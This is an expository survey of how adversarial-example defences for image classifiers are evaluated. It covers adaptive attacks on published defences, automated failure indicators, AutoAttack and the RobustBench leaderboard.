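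An attack that stops too early makes a network look robust. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the success rate against the number of steps and checking that doubling the number doesn't raise it. With a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, gradient-based attacks usually converge in fewer than 1,000 steps. Attacks without gradients may need more than 100,000 queries, and one defence took a million gradient steps to evaluate. Hardly any realistic attacker could afford 100 steps but not 1,000. (Passing the doubling test is not enough, though. On a distilled network whose gradient is exactly zero, twice as many steps also change nothing.)

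Running several attacks helps only if they differ substantially. PGD and iterated FGSM are nearly the same apart from the starting point, so a defence that stops one will probably stop the other. The guidelines suggest adding an attack that uses no gradients and one that uses only the predicted label, to test for masked gradients. This test works badly on randomised defences, which also hamper most gradient-free attacks. Testing only with the attack used in training can also mislead, since the network may have adapted to it.

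Evaluators should combine the results of several attacks image by image. Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 4 out of ten and another fools images 4 to 7. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but only three images withstand both, so the true robust accuracy is at most 30%.

A curve of accuracy against ε shows whether the accuracy stops falling or never reaches 0%, which are two of the five warning signs. On MNIST, any claim of a median L2 distortion of 9 or more must be false, because the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9.

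Several other checks work like the controls in an experiment, and if an attack fails one, something is wrong with the attack. If a defence makes random choices, the attack should succeed once those choices are fixed. It should also succeed on a version of the network without the defensive parts. A newly invented attack should break a defence that earlier attacks have already broken.

Finally, designers should release their code and the exact trained network they tested, preferably with a one-line script that classifies an image. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as attacking them.

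Carlini and colleagues put all this into a checklist, but they call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn against following it blindly. A useless defence might pass every item, and Mądry's adversarial training, one of the strongest defences known at the time, did not pass them all. An appendix to *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) shows how easily the checklist can be filled in mechanically. Its entry for the threat model mostly names things the defence lacks, such as a detector or obfuscated gradients, and says little about the attacker. The appendix also lists the standard Carlini–Wagner attack as adaptive, although it adds an attack built for this particular model.

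### Thirteen defences and what remained of them

By 2020, nearly every new defence paper reported adaptive attacks, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues asked whether these evaluations were now reliable. They chose thirteen defences from the leading conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and circumvented all of them.

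They picked defences that each illustrated a different idea, and when they expected two to fail in the same way, they took only one. The thirteen are not a random sample, so the study can't show what share of all published defences would fail. They kept every defence they initially selected, including any that proved hard to attack. All the designers claimed white-box robustness and supplied their code, either publicly or on request.

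The table lists the original results as Tramèr and colleagues report them. Percentages are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 8/255 (about 0.031) unless otherwise noted. A dash means they give no comparable figure.

| Defence | How it works | Original result | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | keeps only the largest outputs in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
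| The Odds are Odd | rejects images whose logits shift under noise | 71.4% detected | 0% detected |
| Generative classifier | models how images of each class arise | – | 0% |
| Sparse Fourier transform | compresses the image first (MNIST, L0) | over 75% at 55 pixels | median distortion of 14.8 pixels |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | draws each class towards a fixed point | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | gives each class a code that many networks spell out | 57% | under 5% |
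| Ensemble diversity | trains several networks to differ | 48.4% (ε = 0.01) | 0% (ε = 0.01) |
| EMPIR | takes a vote among networks of different numerical precision | 13.5% (ε = 0.1) | 1.5% |
| Temporal dependency | compares transcripts of part and all of a recording (speech) | – | always evaded |
| Mixup inference | blends the input with other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | deletes random pixels and fills them in | 50% | 32% |
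| Asymmetrical adversarial training | trains one robust detector per class | 55% | 37% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | tests how the label reacts to noise and to an attack | – | 0% |

The 24% accuracy for the Max-Mahalanobis loss was measured before Tramèr and colleagues adapted the attack, and may not be the figure its designers reported. The speech detector raised the median L∞ distortion from 41 to 46, on a scale with 65,536 levels.

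The defences described as "circumvented" kept very different levels of accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to show that the original figures were too high, not to reduce every network to 0%. The three defences that kept more than 30% accuracy all used some form of adversarial training, which probably accounts for most of their remaining accuracy. For example, the network used with mixup inference had a robust accuracy of 42.5% without the blending, so the defence added at most about one percentage point. ME-Net seems to help a little by itself. It kept 15% accuracy without adversarial training, and its classifier kept about 10% even when the attackers removed the step that deletes and restores pixels.

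In his talk on evaluating defences, Carlini compares what different fields call broken, and credits the comparison to David Evans. Cryptographers call a cipher broken if an attack succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁷ when the probability should be 2⁻¹²⁸. Machine learning researchers are content if attacks on a defence succeed half the time, and call it broken when they always succeed.

### Why the original adaptive attacks failed

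The attackers of 2018 had needed new techniques, but those of 2020 found that existing ones were sufficient and that the defences' designers had applied them badly. Three of the thirteen papers had no real adaptive evaluation. Many of the others reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that this was partly because papers on attacks usually describe only the final, successful attack and not how the attackers found it. They therefore included their first guesses and failed attempts in their own paper.

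ME-Net's original evaluation used BPDA because the defence's preprocessing has no useful gradient, but it handled the preprocessing's randomness only by restarting the attack several times. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged 40 gradients at each step, the accuracy under attack of the version without adversarial training fell from 35% to 15%. The original evaluation of mixup inference did use averaging, but over the finished perturbations from separate attacks. That rarely produces a successful attack if the separate attacks have failed, whereas averaging gradients within each step gives the attack a better direction.

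The ensemble diversity defence was originally tested against many attacks, but several were close relatives of PGD with only 10 steps. Tripling the step size lowered the accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy then fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three runs per image. Adding a different attack, which starts from a distant misclassified image and follows the decision boundary towards the original, lowered it to 5%, and repeating that attack lowered it to 0%. Most of the robustness first reported therefore came from weak attack settings, which the guidelines' convergence test would have exposed.

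### k-winners-take-all

Most defences that mask gradients do so by accident, but k-winners-take-all does it on purpose. After each layer it applies

$$\phi_k(v)_j=\begin{cases}v_j & \text{if } v_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } v,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With k = 1, outputs of (3.00, 2.99) become (3.00, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the second output to 3.01, the result jumps to (0, 3.01), and the next layer receives a very different input. Real networks have many such jumps. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the difference between the correct label's logit and the largest other logit, and found that it jumped repeatedly as they changed the image by up to 0.1%.

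The designers had tested the defence with 20 to 40 steps of gradient-based attacks and with adversarial examples transferred from a separately trained copy, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. But two networks with the same architecture can differ considerably in their internal workings, and even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so a transfer test can't refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

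Running PGD for 400 steps did not solve the problem. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. The loss jumps as the input changes, and a gradient describes only the smooth stretch between two jumps. Suppose the loss falls with a slope of −1 as a pixel gets brighter, but jumps up by 0.03 after every 0.01 of added brightness. The gradient is −1 almost everywhere, so an attacker who wants to raise the loss will darken the pixel. Yet brightening the pixel by 0.1 raises the loss by 10 × 0.03 − 0.1 = 0.2, an overall slope of +2.

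The attackers therefore estimated the slope over a wider area, from M = 20,000 random points around the image. Their printed formula is, up to a constant factor,

$$g(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\Big[\nabla_x\,\text{loss}(x+\eta_j)+\nabla_x\,\text{loss}(x-\eta_j)\Big],$$

where each η_j is random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255. This averages gradients, which would still give −1 in the one-pixel example. In the text, however, they propose to estimate the slope from differences in the loss itself, and these do include the jumps:

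$$g(x)=\frac{1}{M\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\Big[\text{loss}(x+\eta_j)-\text{loss}(x-\eta_j)\Big]\,\eta_j.$$

The printed formula may therefore contain an error, and anyone repeating the attack should check the published code. After 100 steps, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% for the ordinary version of the defence and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The same architecture reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding k-winners-take-all removed almost all the benefit of adversarial training. Thermometer encoding had also reduced that benefit, but by less.

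### The Odds are Odd

This detector rests on the assumption that noise disturbs adversarial examples more than ordinary images. Let y be the label that the network predicts for x, and let η be random noise. For every other class i, the detector measures how much the noise reduces the lead of y over i:

$$\bar\Delta_i(x)=\underbrace{\big(Z(x)_y-Z(x)_i\big)}_{\text{lead without noise}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[Z(x+\eta)_y-Z(x+\eta)_i\big]}_{\text{average lead with noise}}.$$

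The detector rejects an image if noise reduces the predicted class's lead over any other class by more than a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3. For an ordinary image, noise might reduce the lead from 10 to 9, a difference of 1, so the detector accepts it. PGD keeps raising the lead until its last step, perhaps to 40, and noise might reduce that to 20, a difference of 20. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops just across the decision boundary, where noise might reduce a lead of 0.1 to −5, a difference of 5.1. The detector therefore rejects both adversarial examples.

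The designers had also combined PGD with EOT, which makes the wrong label hold up better under noise. This had only limited success, because PGD still produced an abnormally large lead without noise. An attacker needs an image with a normal lead and a normal response to noise, and the easiest way to get one is to imitate an ordinary image. Tramèr and colleagues took an unaltered image x_t from another class and minimised

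$$\|Z(x')-Z(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the adversarial examples. A version of the detector with ten kinds of noise needed more computation but caught only 10%, because it has to loosen its thresholds to avoid rejecting too many ordinary images. When the attackers averaged this new loss over the noise, the detection rate fell to 0%, lower than the rate for ordinary images. The designers had been right to use EOT, but they had applied it to the wrong objective.

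Matching the logits, or the outputs of an inner layer, also defeated the generative classifier. The same approach could work against many other detectors, because any statistic computed from the matched values will look normal. It will probably work less well if the classifier is adversarially trained, since other researchers have found it hard to make such networks reproduce the logits of another class. Tramèr and colleagues leave open the question of combining a detector with an adversarially trained classifier.

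### Error-correcting output codes

Engineers protect messages against errors by choosing codewords that differ in many places, so a receiver can recognise a word even after a few bits have flipped. This defence gives each class a codeword of zeros and ones, trains a separate network to predict each bit, and returns the class whose codeword is closest to the predictions. Because each network learns a different task, the designers hoped that an adversarial example for one would rarely fool the others.

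They reported about 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, but a perturbation of that size can turn every image the same grey, which reduces a classifier to random guessing at 10% accuracy. Their accuracy fell as ε increased, which they considered crucial evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the defence did mask gradients, because accuracy should have fallen much further.

The code showed why it had not. Each network's output z passes through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The program then takes a logarithm, applies a softmax and takes another logarithm for the cross-entropy loss. In exact arithmetic these operations largely undo one another, but a computer rounds its numbers. At z = 20 the sigmoid differs from 1 by only 2 × 10⁻⁹, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds away. The slope of the sigmoid is s(1 − s), where s is its value,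 so a program that uses the rounded value computes a slope of exactly zero, much as happens with a distilled network.

The attackers deleted the sigmoid and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with Carlini and Wagner's logit-based loss. This reduced accuracy from the claimed 57% to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels separately, with five random starts for each, and kept any adversarial example PGD found, even if later steps moved away from it. This reduced accuracy to below 5%.

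### Simple attacks and losses that match the defence

In all thirteen cases, the successful attack was simpler than the adaptive attacks in the paper that proposed the defence. Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with plain gradient descent and adding to it only when it fails, because every addition can introduce an error and makes a failure harder to explain.

"Turning a Weakness into a Strength" proposes a detector that accepts an image only if its label survives random noise and an attack can change the label in a few steps. To pass both tests, the paper's own attack minimised a sum of four losses, with an adjustable weight for only one of them. It also used PGD with the raw gradient instead of its sign, so it took tiny steps wherever the network was confident. The 2020 attack needs no combined loss. It uses ordinary PGD to make a confident adversarial example and then searches the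 straight line between that example and the original image. Points near the adversarial example are too far from the decision boundary to pass the second test, and points near the boundary fail the noise test. A binary search usually finds a point in between that passes both.

The loss must also be what Tramèr and colleagues call consistent, meaning that a higher value always gives a stronger attack. One version of asymmetrical adversarial training gives an image the label whose detector has the highest score, and its designers attacked it by raising the highest score among the wrong labels. Suppose the correct label scores 5 and the others 3 and 1. Raising every score by 4 increases this loss from 3 to 7 but doesn't change the label, so even a perfect optimiser could fail. The new attack chooses one wrong label, raises its score relative to the highest other score until the image gets that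 label, then raises the score further so that the defence accepts the image. It repeats this for each wrong label and keeps the best result.

The Max-Mahalanobis defence labels an image by finding the closest of several fixed points in the network's output space. Its largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200, which reminded the attackers of defensive distillation. Dividing the logits by a constant, as earlier attacks on distillation had done, only lowered the accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. Minimising the distance to each wrong class's point, the same distance the defence uses to label images, lowered it to less than 0.5%.

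Tramèr and colleagues sometimes chose a simple loss over a consistent one. EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks, so an attacker needs to fool only two of them. Tramèr and colleagues instead built their loss from the average of all three networks' probabilities. They knew this loss was not consistent, but the attack succeeded.

### Automatic checks for a failing attack

Much of this advice depends on someone noticing that an attack has gone wrong. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned several common failures into six tests that a program can run:

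- **Unavailable gradients:** the gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error.
- **Unstable predictions:** the loss changes by an average of 10% or more when the image moves by a tiny random amount.
- **Silent success:** the attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that is not adversarial.
- **Incomplete optimisation:** the loss was still improving when the attack stopped.
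- **Transfer failure:** the result fools the substitute network used for the attack but not the real defence.
- **Unconstrained attack failure:** the attack fails even with no limit on distortion.

For the fourth test they keep track of the lowest loss found so far. If mᵢ is that loss after i steps, the share of the total improvement that came in the last k of n steps is

$$D=\frac{m_{n-k}-m_n}{m_0-m_n}.$$

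If the lowest loss fell from 5 to 1 in total, and from 1.2 to 1 in the last ten steps, D is 0.2/4, or 5%. The indicator is triggered when D is at least 1%.

They repeated the original evaluations of seven defences on 100 images each and then repaired the attacks as the indicators suggested:

| Defence | Indicators triggered | Original attack | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 1% |
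| k-winners-take-all | unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67% | 9% |
| Input transformations | unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 77% | 1% |
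| JPEG compression | unavailable gradients, transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 3% |

No indicator fired for an undefended network or for an adversarially trained one with 48% robust accuracy. Pintor and colleagues already knew that most of the original evaluations were wrong, so the table partly shows that the indicators detect the failures they were built to detect. The result for deep neural rejection is better evidence, because nobody had broken that defence before. Some of the defence's designers, including Biggio, also worked on the indicators.

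The silent-success test revealed that four popular attack libraries, CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks, contained versions of PGD that returned the last image instead of the best one. Every evaluation that used these versions may have overstated robustness, though Pintor and colleagues did not measure by how much.

They also tested six recent defences with two automated variants of PGD. The unconstrained attack, which has no limit on distortion, failed on at least two of ten images for every defence, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. That conclusion goes further than their evidence. An attack that fails without a limit is clearly imperfect, but it may still work well within 8/255, and they don't report a better attack that lowered any of the six accuracies.

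### Does the result depend on the attacker's skill?

If every defence needs its own attack, a defence's measured robustness depends partly on who attacks it. A defence with 50% robust accuracy under a clumsy attack may be worse than one with 40% under an expert's attack. Evaluators also can't tell when they have tried hard enough, since someone may always find a stronger attack later. Pintor and colleagues concede that deciding whether an attack is really adaptive is mostly subjective.

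The studies themselves contain evidence for this objection. Tramèr and colleagues at first believed that asymmetrical adversarial training would resist them, and while attacking the generative classifier they overlooked a much simpler method until late. On k-winners-take-all, the attack repaired with the indicators left 9% where theirs had left at most 0.16%, although Carlini worked on both studies. (Two of the indicators were still on, which correctly showed that the repaired attack could be improved.)

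Running the same fixed attack on every defence can give wrong results, even if they look comparable. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. They compared their results with those of AutoAttack, an automated set of attacks, on four of the thirteen defences. AutoAttack only partly succeeded on two that they had broken completely, and it could not be applied directly to detectors.

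A failed attack may only reflect the attacker's lack of skill, but anyone can verify a successful one by checking that the adversarial example fools the model and stays within the limit. Twelve of the thirteen teams confirmed the attacks on their defences, and the thirteenth did not reply. Defences are easier to compare if each gets credit only for images that withstand every attack tried so far. For the same reason, under the guidelines, researchers should cite the lowest accuracy that anyone has found for an earlier defence, not the figure in the original paper.

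The lack of a stopping rule is less fully resolved. Tramèr and colleagues explained why they stopped attacking asymmetrical adversarial training at 37% accuracy. The defence was simple and showed no sign of masked gradients, and its detectors responded to recognisable features of each class, as other robust networks do. Their attack was also simple, which left little room for mistakes, and doubling the steps to 200 with 10 random starts lowered the accuracy by only one more percentage point. These are good reasons to expect little further change, but deciding to stop still requires judgement, even when a set of indicators detects no problem. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge this, comparing their tests to software testing, which can find bugs but can't show that none remain.

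In practice, other people continue evaluating a defence after publication if they have the code and a reason to use it. Few were doing this by 2019, when Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper re-evaluated earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

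## The AutoAttack test and the RobustBench leaderboard

Breaking published defences by hand takes expert work on each one, and few people do it. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed AutoAttack as an easier first step. It is a fixed set of four attacks that anyone can run without choosing any settings. AutoAttack has become the usual test for L2 and L∞ robustness, and the public leaderboard RobustBench ranks defences by it.

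### Why a test without settings?

Croce and Hein observed that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could report badly wrong robustness figures. They blamed the lack of a testing procedure that works without retuning for each new defence. PGD, the most popular attack, needs a step size, which the defence's designer usually chooses. A poor choice makes the defence look more robust than it is.

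The best step size differed from network to network in their tests. Taking more steps didn't make up for a bad step size, because the loss soon stopped rising for all but extremely small steps, and those did no better in the end. A paper that reports 1,000 steps of PGD may therefore have used a weaker attack than one that reports 100.

Croce and Hein saw two more causes of failure, the cross-entropy loss and the habit of testing with several similar variants of PGD. AutoAttack includes a remedy for each. They call its attacks "parameter-free" because they chose the settings once and used them for every network, dataset and distance.

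### A step size that adjusts itself

Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with large steps, to explore the allowed region, and halves the step size when progress slows. For an L∞ limit it first takes an ordinary PGD step of size η and then mixes it with the previous movement:

$$z_{k+1}=\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_k+\eta\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\text{loss}(x_k,y)\big)\Big),$$

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_k+0.75\,(z_{k+1}-x_k)+0.25\,(x_k-x_{k-1})\Big).$$

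The step size η starts at 2ε, the full width of the allowed region. APGD reviews it at fixed checkpoints, which in a run of 100 steps come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves η if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- η did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

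After halving η, APGD restarts from the best image it has found. With ε = 8/255, for example, η starts at 16/255. If only 12 of the first 22 steps raise the loss, η falls to 8/255, but 17 successful steps would have been enough to keep it at 16/255. Halving at all eight checkpoints would reduce η to a sixteenth of one brightness level.

The checkpoints scale with the length of the run, so a 1,000-step run allows 220 steps of exploration before the first checkpoint. In a longer run, the loss rises more slowly at the start but ends higher.

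Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. It mostly lost on networks with masked gradients, where PGD with steps of 2ε worked best because it behaves rather like a random search. The average gain was small. With the loss described next, robust accuracy was 48.53% under APGD and 50.47% under the most successful single version of PGD. APGD's main advantage is that users don't have to guess which version of PGD to use.

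### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

Defensive distillation showed that cross-entropy can lose its gradient when the logits are large. Carlini and Wagner's loss, the difference between two logits, keeps its gradient, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein removed this dependence by dividing by another difference. Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

$$\text{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{Z_y-\max_{i\neq y}Z_i}{Z_{(1)}-Z_{(3)}},$$

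where Z₍₁₎ is the largest logit and Z₍₃₎ the third largest. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the label is correct and becomes positive once a wrong label wins. If a network's designer multiplies every logit by 100, the loss becomes

$$-\frac{100\,Z_y-100\max_{i\neq y}Z_i}{100\,Z_{(1)}-100\,Z_{(3)}}=-\frac{Z_y-\max_{i\neq y}Z_i}{Z_{(1)}-Z_{(3)}},$$

which is the same as before, and so is its gradient.

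If a network outputs logits of 10, 8 and 5, with 10 for the correct label, the DLR loss is −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying the logits by 100 leaves the loss at −200/500 = −0.4, but Carlini and Wagner's logit difference grows from 2 to 200, and cross-entropy falls from 0.13 to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the DLR loss either.

One defence in Croce and Hein's study, based on controlling a network's level sets, classified 81.30% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. APGD lowered this accuracy to 79.67% with the cross-entropy loss, but to 41.16% with the DLR loss. When Croce and Hein divided the network's logits by a large constant, ordinary PGD with cross-entropy also became much more effective, which confirms that the scale of the logits had been the problem.

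AutoAttack uses a targeted version of the DLR loss, which compares the correct label with a chosen wrong label t:

$$\text{DLR}_t(x,y)=-\frac{Z_y-Z_t}{Z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\big(Z_{(3)}+Z_{(4)}\big)}.$$

The denominator has to change because the target may have the third-largest logit. The original denominator would then equal the numerator, so the loss would be constant at −1 and its gradient would be zero. Averaging the third- and fourth-largest logits avoids this. APGD runs once against each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores on the original image. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong labels, so all of them are targeted. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version did better than the untargeted one in 35 of 36 cases, sometimes by 12 percentage points.

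### FAB and Square Attack

APGD runs twice in AutoAttack, with cross-entropy and with the targeted DLR loss. The other two attacks are there because they work differently.

Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, as DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attacks do. It approximates the decision boundary near the current image by a flat surface to choose its next step. The original version needed gradients for every class at every step, which takes too much computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. AutoAttack's targeted version uses only the boundary between the correct label and one target at a time, and tries nine targets. An image counts as fooled if the perturbation FAB finds is within ε.

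Square Attack uses only the network's output scores. It changes a randomly placed square of the image and keeps the change only if the scores move in the attacker's favour. The squares shrink as the search goes on. A defence can't stop the attack by making the gradient useless, because the attack never computes one. AutoAttack gives it 5,000 queries per image. On MNIST, it was the strongest of AutoAttack's four attacks, although the other three have access to the network's internals.

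### Counting each image once

AutoAttack combines its four attacks image by image, as the 2019 guidelines recommend, so an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Even a weak attack can therefore lower the measured robust accuracy if it succeeds on images where the others fail. Suppose that, out of ten images, attack A succeeds on images 1 to 4, B on images 3 to 6 and C only on image 7. Separately, they give robust accuracies of 60%, 60% and 90%. Together they give 30%, compared with 40% without C.

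Running the attacks one after another also saves work, because each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier ones failed. Here A runs on ten images, B on six and C on four, which makes 20 attempts instead of 30.

### More than fifty defences tested again

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 networks from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences. Of these networks, 49 were deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same image. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining deterministic network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the original result, which the designers had obtained with 180 restarts of a PGD variant.

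The table shows robust accuracies for six CIFAR-10 networks at an L∞ limit of 8/255 or 0.031, which is almost the same:

| Defence | Claimed | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
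| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Level sets | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0% | 0% | 35.82% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

APGD with the targeted DLR loss was usually the strongest of the four attacks, and it was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best. The other three each fell far behind on at least one network, by as much as 89 points for APGD with the cross-entropy loss. Combining the attacks still helps against some defences. On the bilateral network, the four together reduced accuracy to 26.93%, about two points lower than the best single attack did.

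Mądry's network lost three points, and most networks trained in much the same way lost less than five. A network could lose far more even if its paper had "adversarial training" in the title. Feature scattering, bilateral training and adversarial interpolation all train on perturbed images, but they generate the perturbations differently, and these networks lost between 24 and 40 points. They had also classified about 90% or more of the unaltered images correctly, which was unusually high for robust networks at the time.

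### RobustBench and its rules

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a leaderboard based on AutoAttack. An earlier website, RobustML, had relied on volunteers to check published claims, but they rarely did. The RobustBench team runs AutoAttack itself on the networks that designers submit. Perturbations are limited to an L∞ norm of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, or to an L2 norm of 0.5 for the two CIFAR datasets.

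To enter, a classifier must meet three conditions:

- Its gradient with respect to the image is generally not zero. This excludes thermometer encoding, for example.
- It makes no random choices when it classifies an image.
- It does not run an optimisation of its own on each image, as Defense-GAN does.

The designers must also describe the defence in a public paper and share the trained network with the team. The leaderboard can list a network temporarily without this if its designers have run AutoAttack themselves, but marks the result as unverified.

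Croce and colleagues argue that these three features often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness, unless the defence comes with a certificate. They also knew of no standard test that works well across defences with these features. They concede that the rules may bias the leaderboard and say they will relax them once a reliable test exists. Randomness can help, and some certificates depend on it.

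The leaderboard has a second column for the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found, so a better attack can correct an AutoAttack result. AutoAttack also displays a warning that its result may be unreliable if Square Attack lowers the robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the three gradient-based attacks have run. Square Attack is a black-box attack, and one of the five warning signs from 2018 is a black-box attack that does better than white-box ones.

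The idea came from k-winners-take-all, a defence that makes the loss jump as the image changes. Square Attack lowered the defence's accuracy by more than ten points after the other attacks had finished. Running Square Attack 30 times instead of once lowered it further, from 18.50% to 7.40%. The attack that Tramèr and colleagues built by hand reduced it to at most 0.16%. AutoAttack had shown that the accuracy originally claimed was far too high, but its own estimate was still about 18 points too high.

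### How far adversarial training has come

The top entries on the leaderboard have always used refinements of Mądry's method, such as larger networks, more training images, stopping training early and averaging the weights. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 44.04% under AutoAttack, while the best entry on RobustBench in late 2020 had 65.87%.

In April 2026 the record robust accuracy on RobustBench was 73.71%, which had stood for nearly two years. The network that set it also classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it with 300 million additional synthetic images and presented it in 2024 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

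Bartoldson and colleagues also measured how robust accuracy grows with the size of the network and the amount and quality of the training data. They predict that it will level off at about 90%. People seem to reach a similar limit on these images, because a perturbation of 8/255 sometimes changes what a small picture shows. The prediction extends a curve well past the best network trained so far, so the 90% figure is much less certain than the 73.71%. If it is roughly right, a claim of 95% robust accuracy at 8/255 would be a reason to suspect that the attack was too weak.

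RobustBench ranks a defence called MeanSparse second, although it scores higher than the record holder under AutoAttack. MeanSparse adds an operation to a trained network that removes small variations in the network's inner values around their averages. With this addition, Bartoldson's network scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under APGD with BPDA, which replaces a gradient that hinders the attack with a usable one. RobustBench bases its ranking on the lower figure. On CIFAR-100, it lists 44.78% for MeanSparse under AutoAttack and 42.25% under APGD with BPDA.

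In both cases the corrected figure is slightly lower than that of the network without MeanSparse, which scored 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.66% on CIFAR-100. The apparent improvement probably came from damage to the gradient. The automatic warning did not appear for either network. It depends on Square Attack finding adversarial examples that the gradient-based attacks missed, and Square Attack is often too weak to do this on a network that is already quite robust.

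On ImageNet, a MeanSparse network also set the record in June 2024, with 59.64% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with the previous best of 59.56%. Given the corrections on the CIFAR datasets, a gain of 0.08 points is no evidence of an improvement, so the best accuracy at that date can only be given as about 59.6%. Accuracy has still risen greatly since AutoAttack appeared in 2020, when the one ImageNet network that Croce and Hein tested at this limit had 27.6%.

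### Randomised defences and purification

AutoAttack has a version for randomised defences. In this version, APGD averages 20 gradients at every step, as in EOT, and Square Attack accepts a change only if it helps on average over 20 runs. Croce and Hein leave out FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can restore the correct label.

They used this version in nine tests of randomised networks, and accuracy was lower than claimed every time, in seven cases by more than 10 points. For JEM-10, a classifier that also learns how likely an image is, robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 47.6% to 9.9%. For the adversarially trained version of ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and fills them in, it fell from 52.8% to 26.3%. Tramèr and colleagues had reached 32% with an attack made by hand, though Croce and Hein tested only 1,000 images. Without adversarial training,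 the attack made by hand was stronger, reducing ME-Net's accuracy to 15%, compared with 18.2% for AutoAttack.

The randomised version can work well, but the choice of 20 gradients is arbitrary. Attacking a defence with more randomness may require more, and evaluators cannot tell from the result whether 20 were enough.

Purification with a diffusion model is even harder to test. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise a little at a time. The defence adds enough random noise to the image to drown out the perturbation, uses the model to remove the noise, and classifies the result. It has the same aim as PixelDefend but uses a much better model of natural images.

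The added noise makes the output random, and the gradient has to pass through a long chain of denoising steps. If there are 100 of these steps, an APGD run of 100 iterations with 20 gradients each would use the denoising network 200,000 times for a single image and need about as many backward passes. Standard AutoAttack adds nine targeted runs. Evaluators therefore have good reason to save computation by approximating the gradient, averaging fewer runs or testing fewer images, but each shortcut can weaken the attack and make the defence look better.

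RobustBench avoids the problem by excluding randomised defences. A high AutoAttack figure for a purification defence is therefore not comparable with the figures on the leaderboard, even if the dataset and ε are the same.

### Dummy classes

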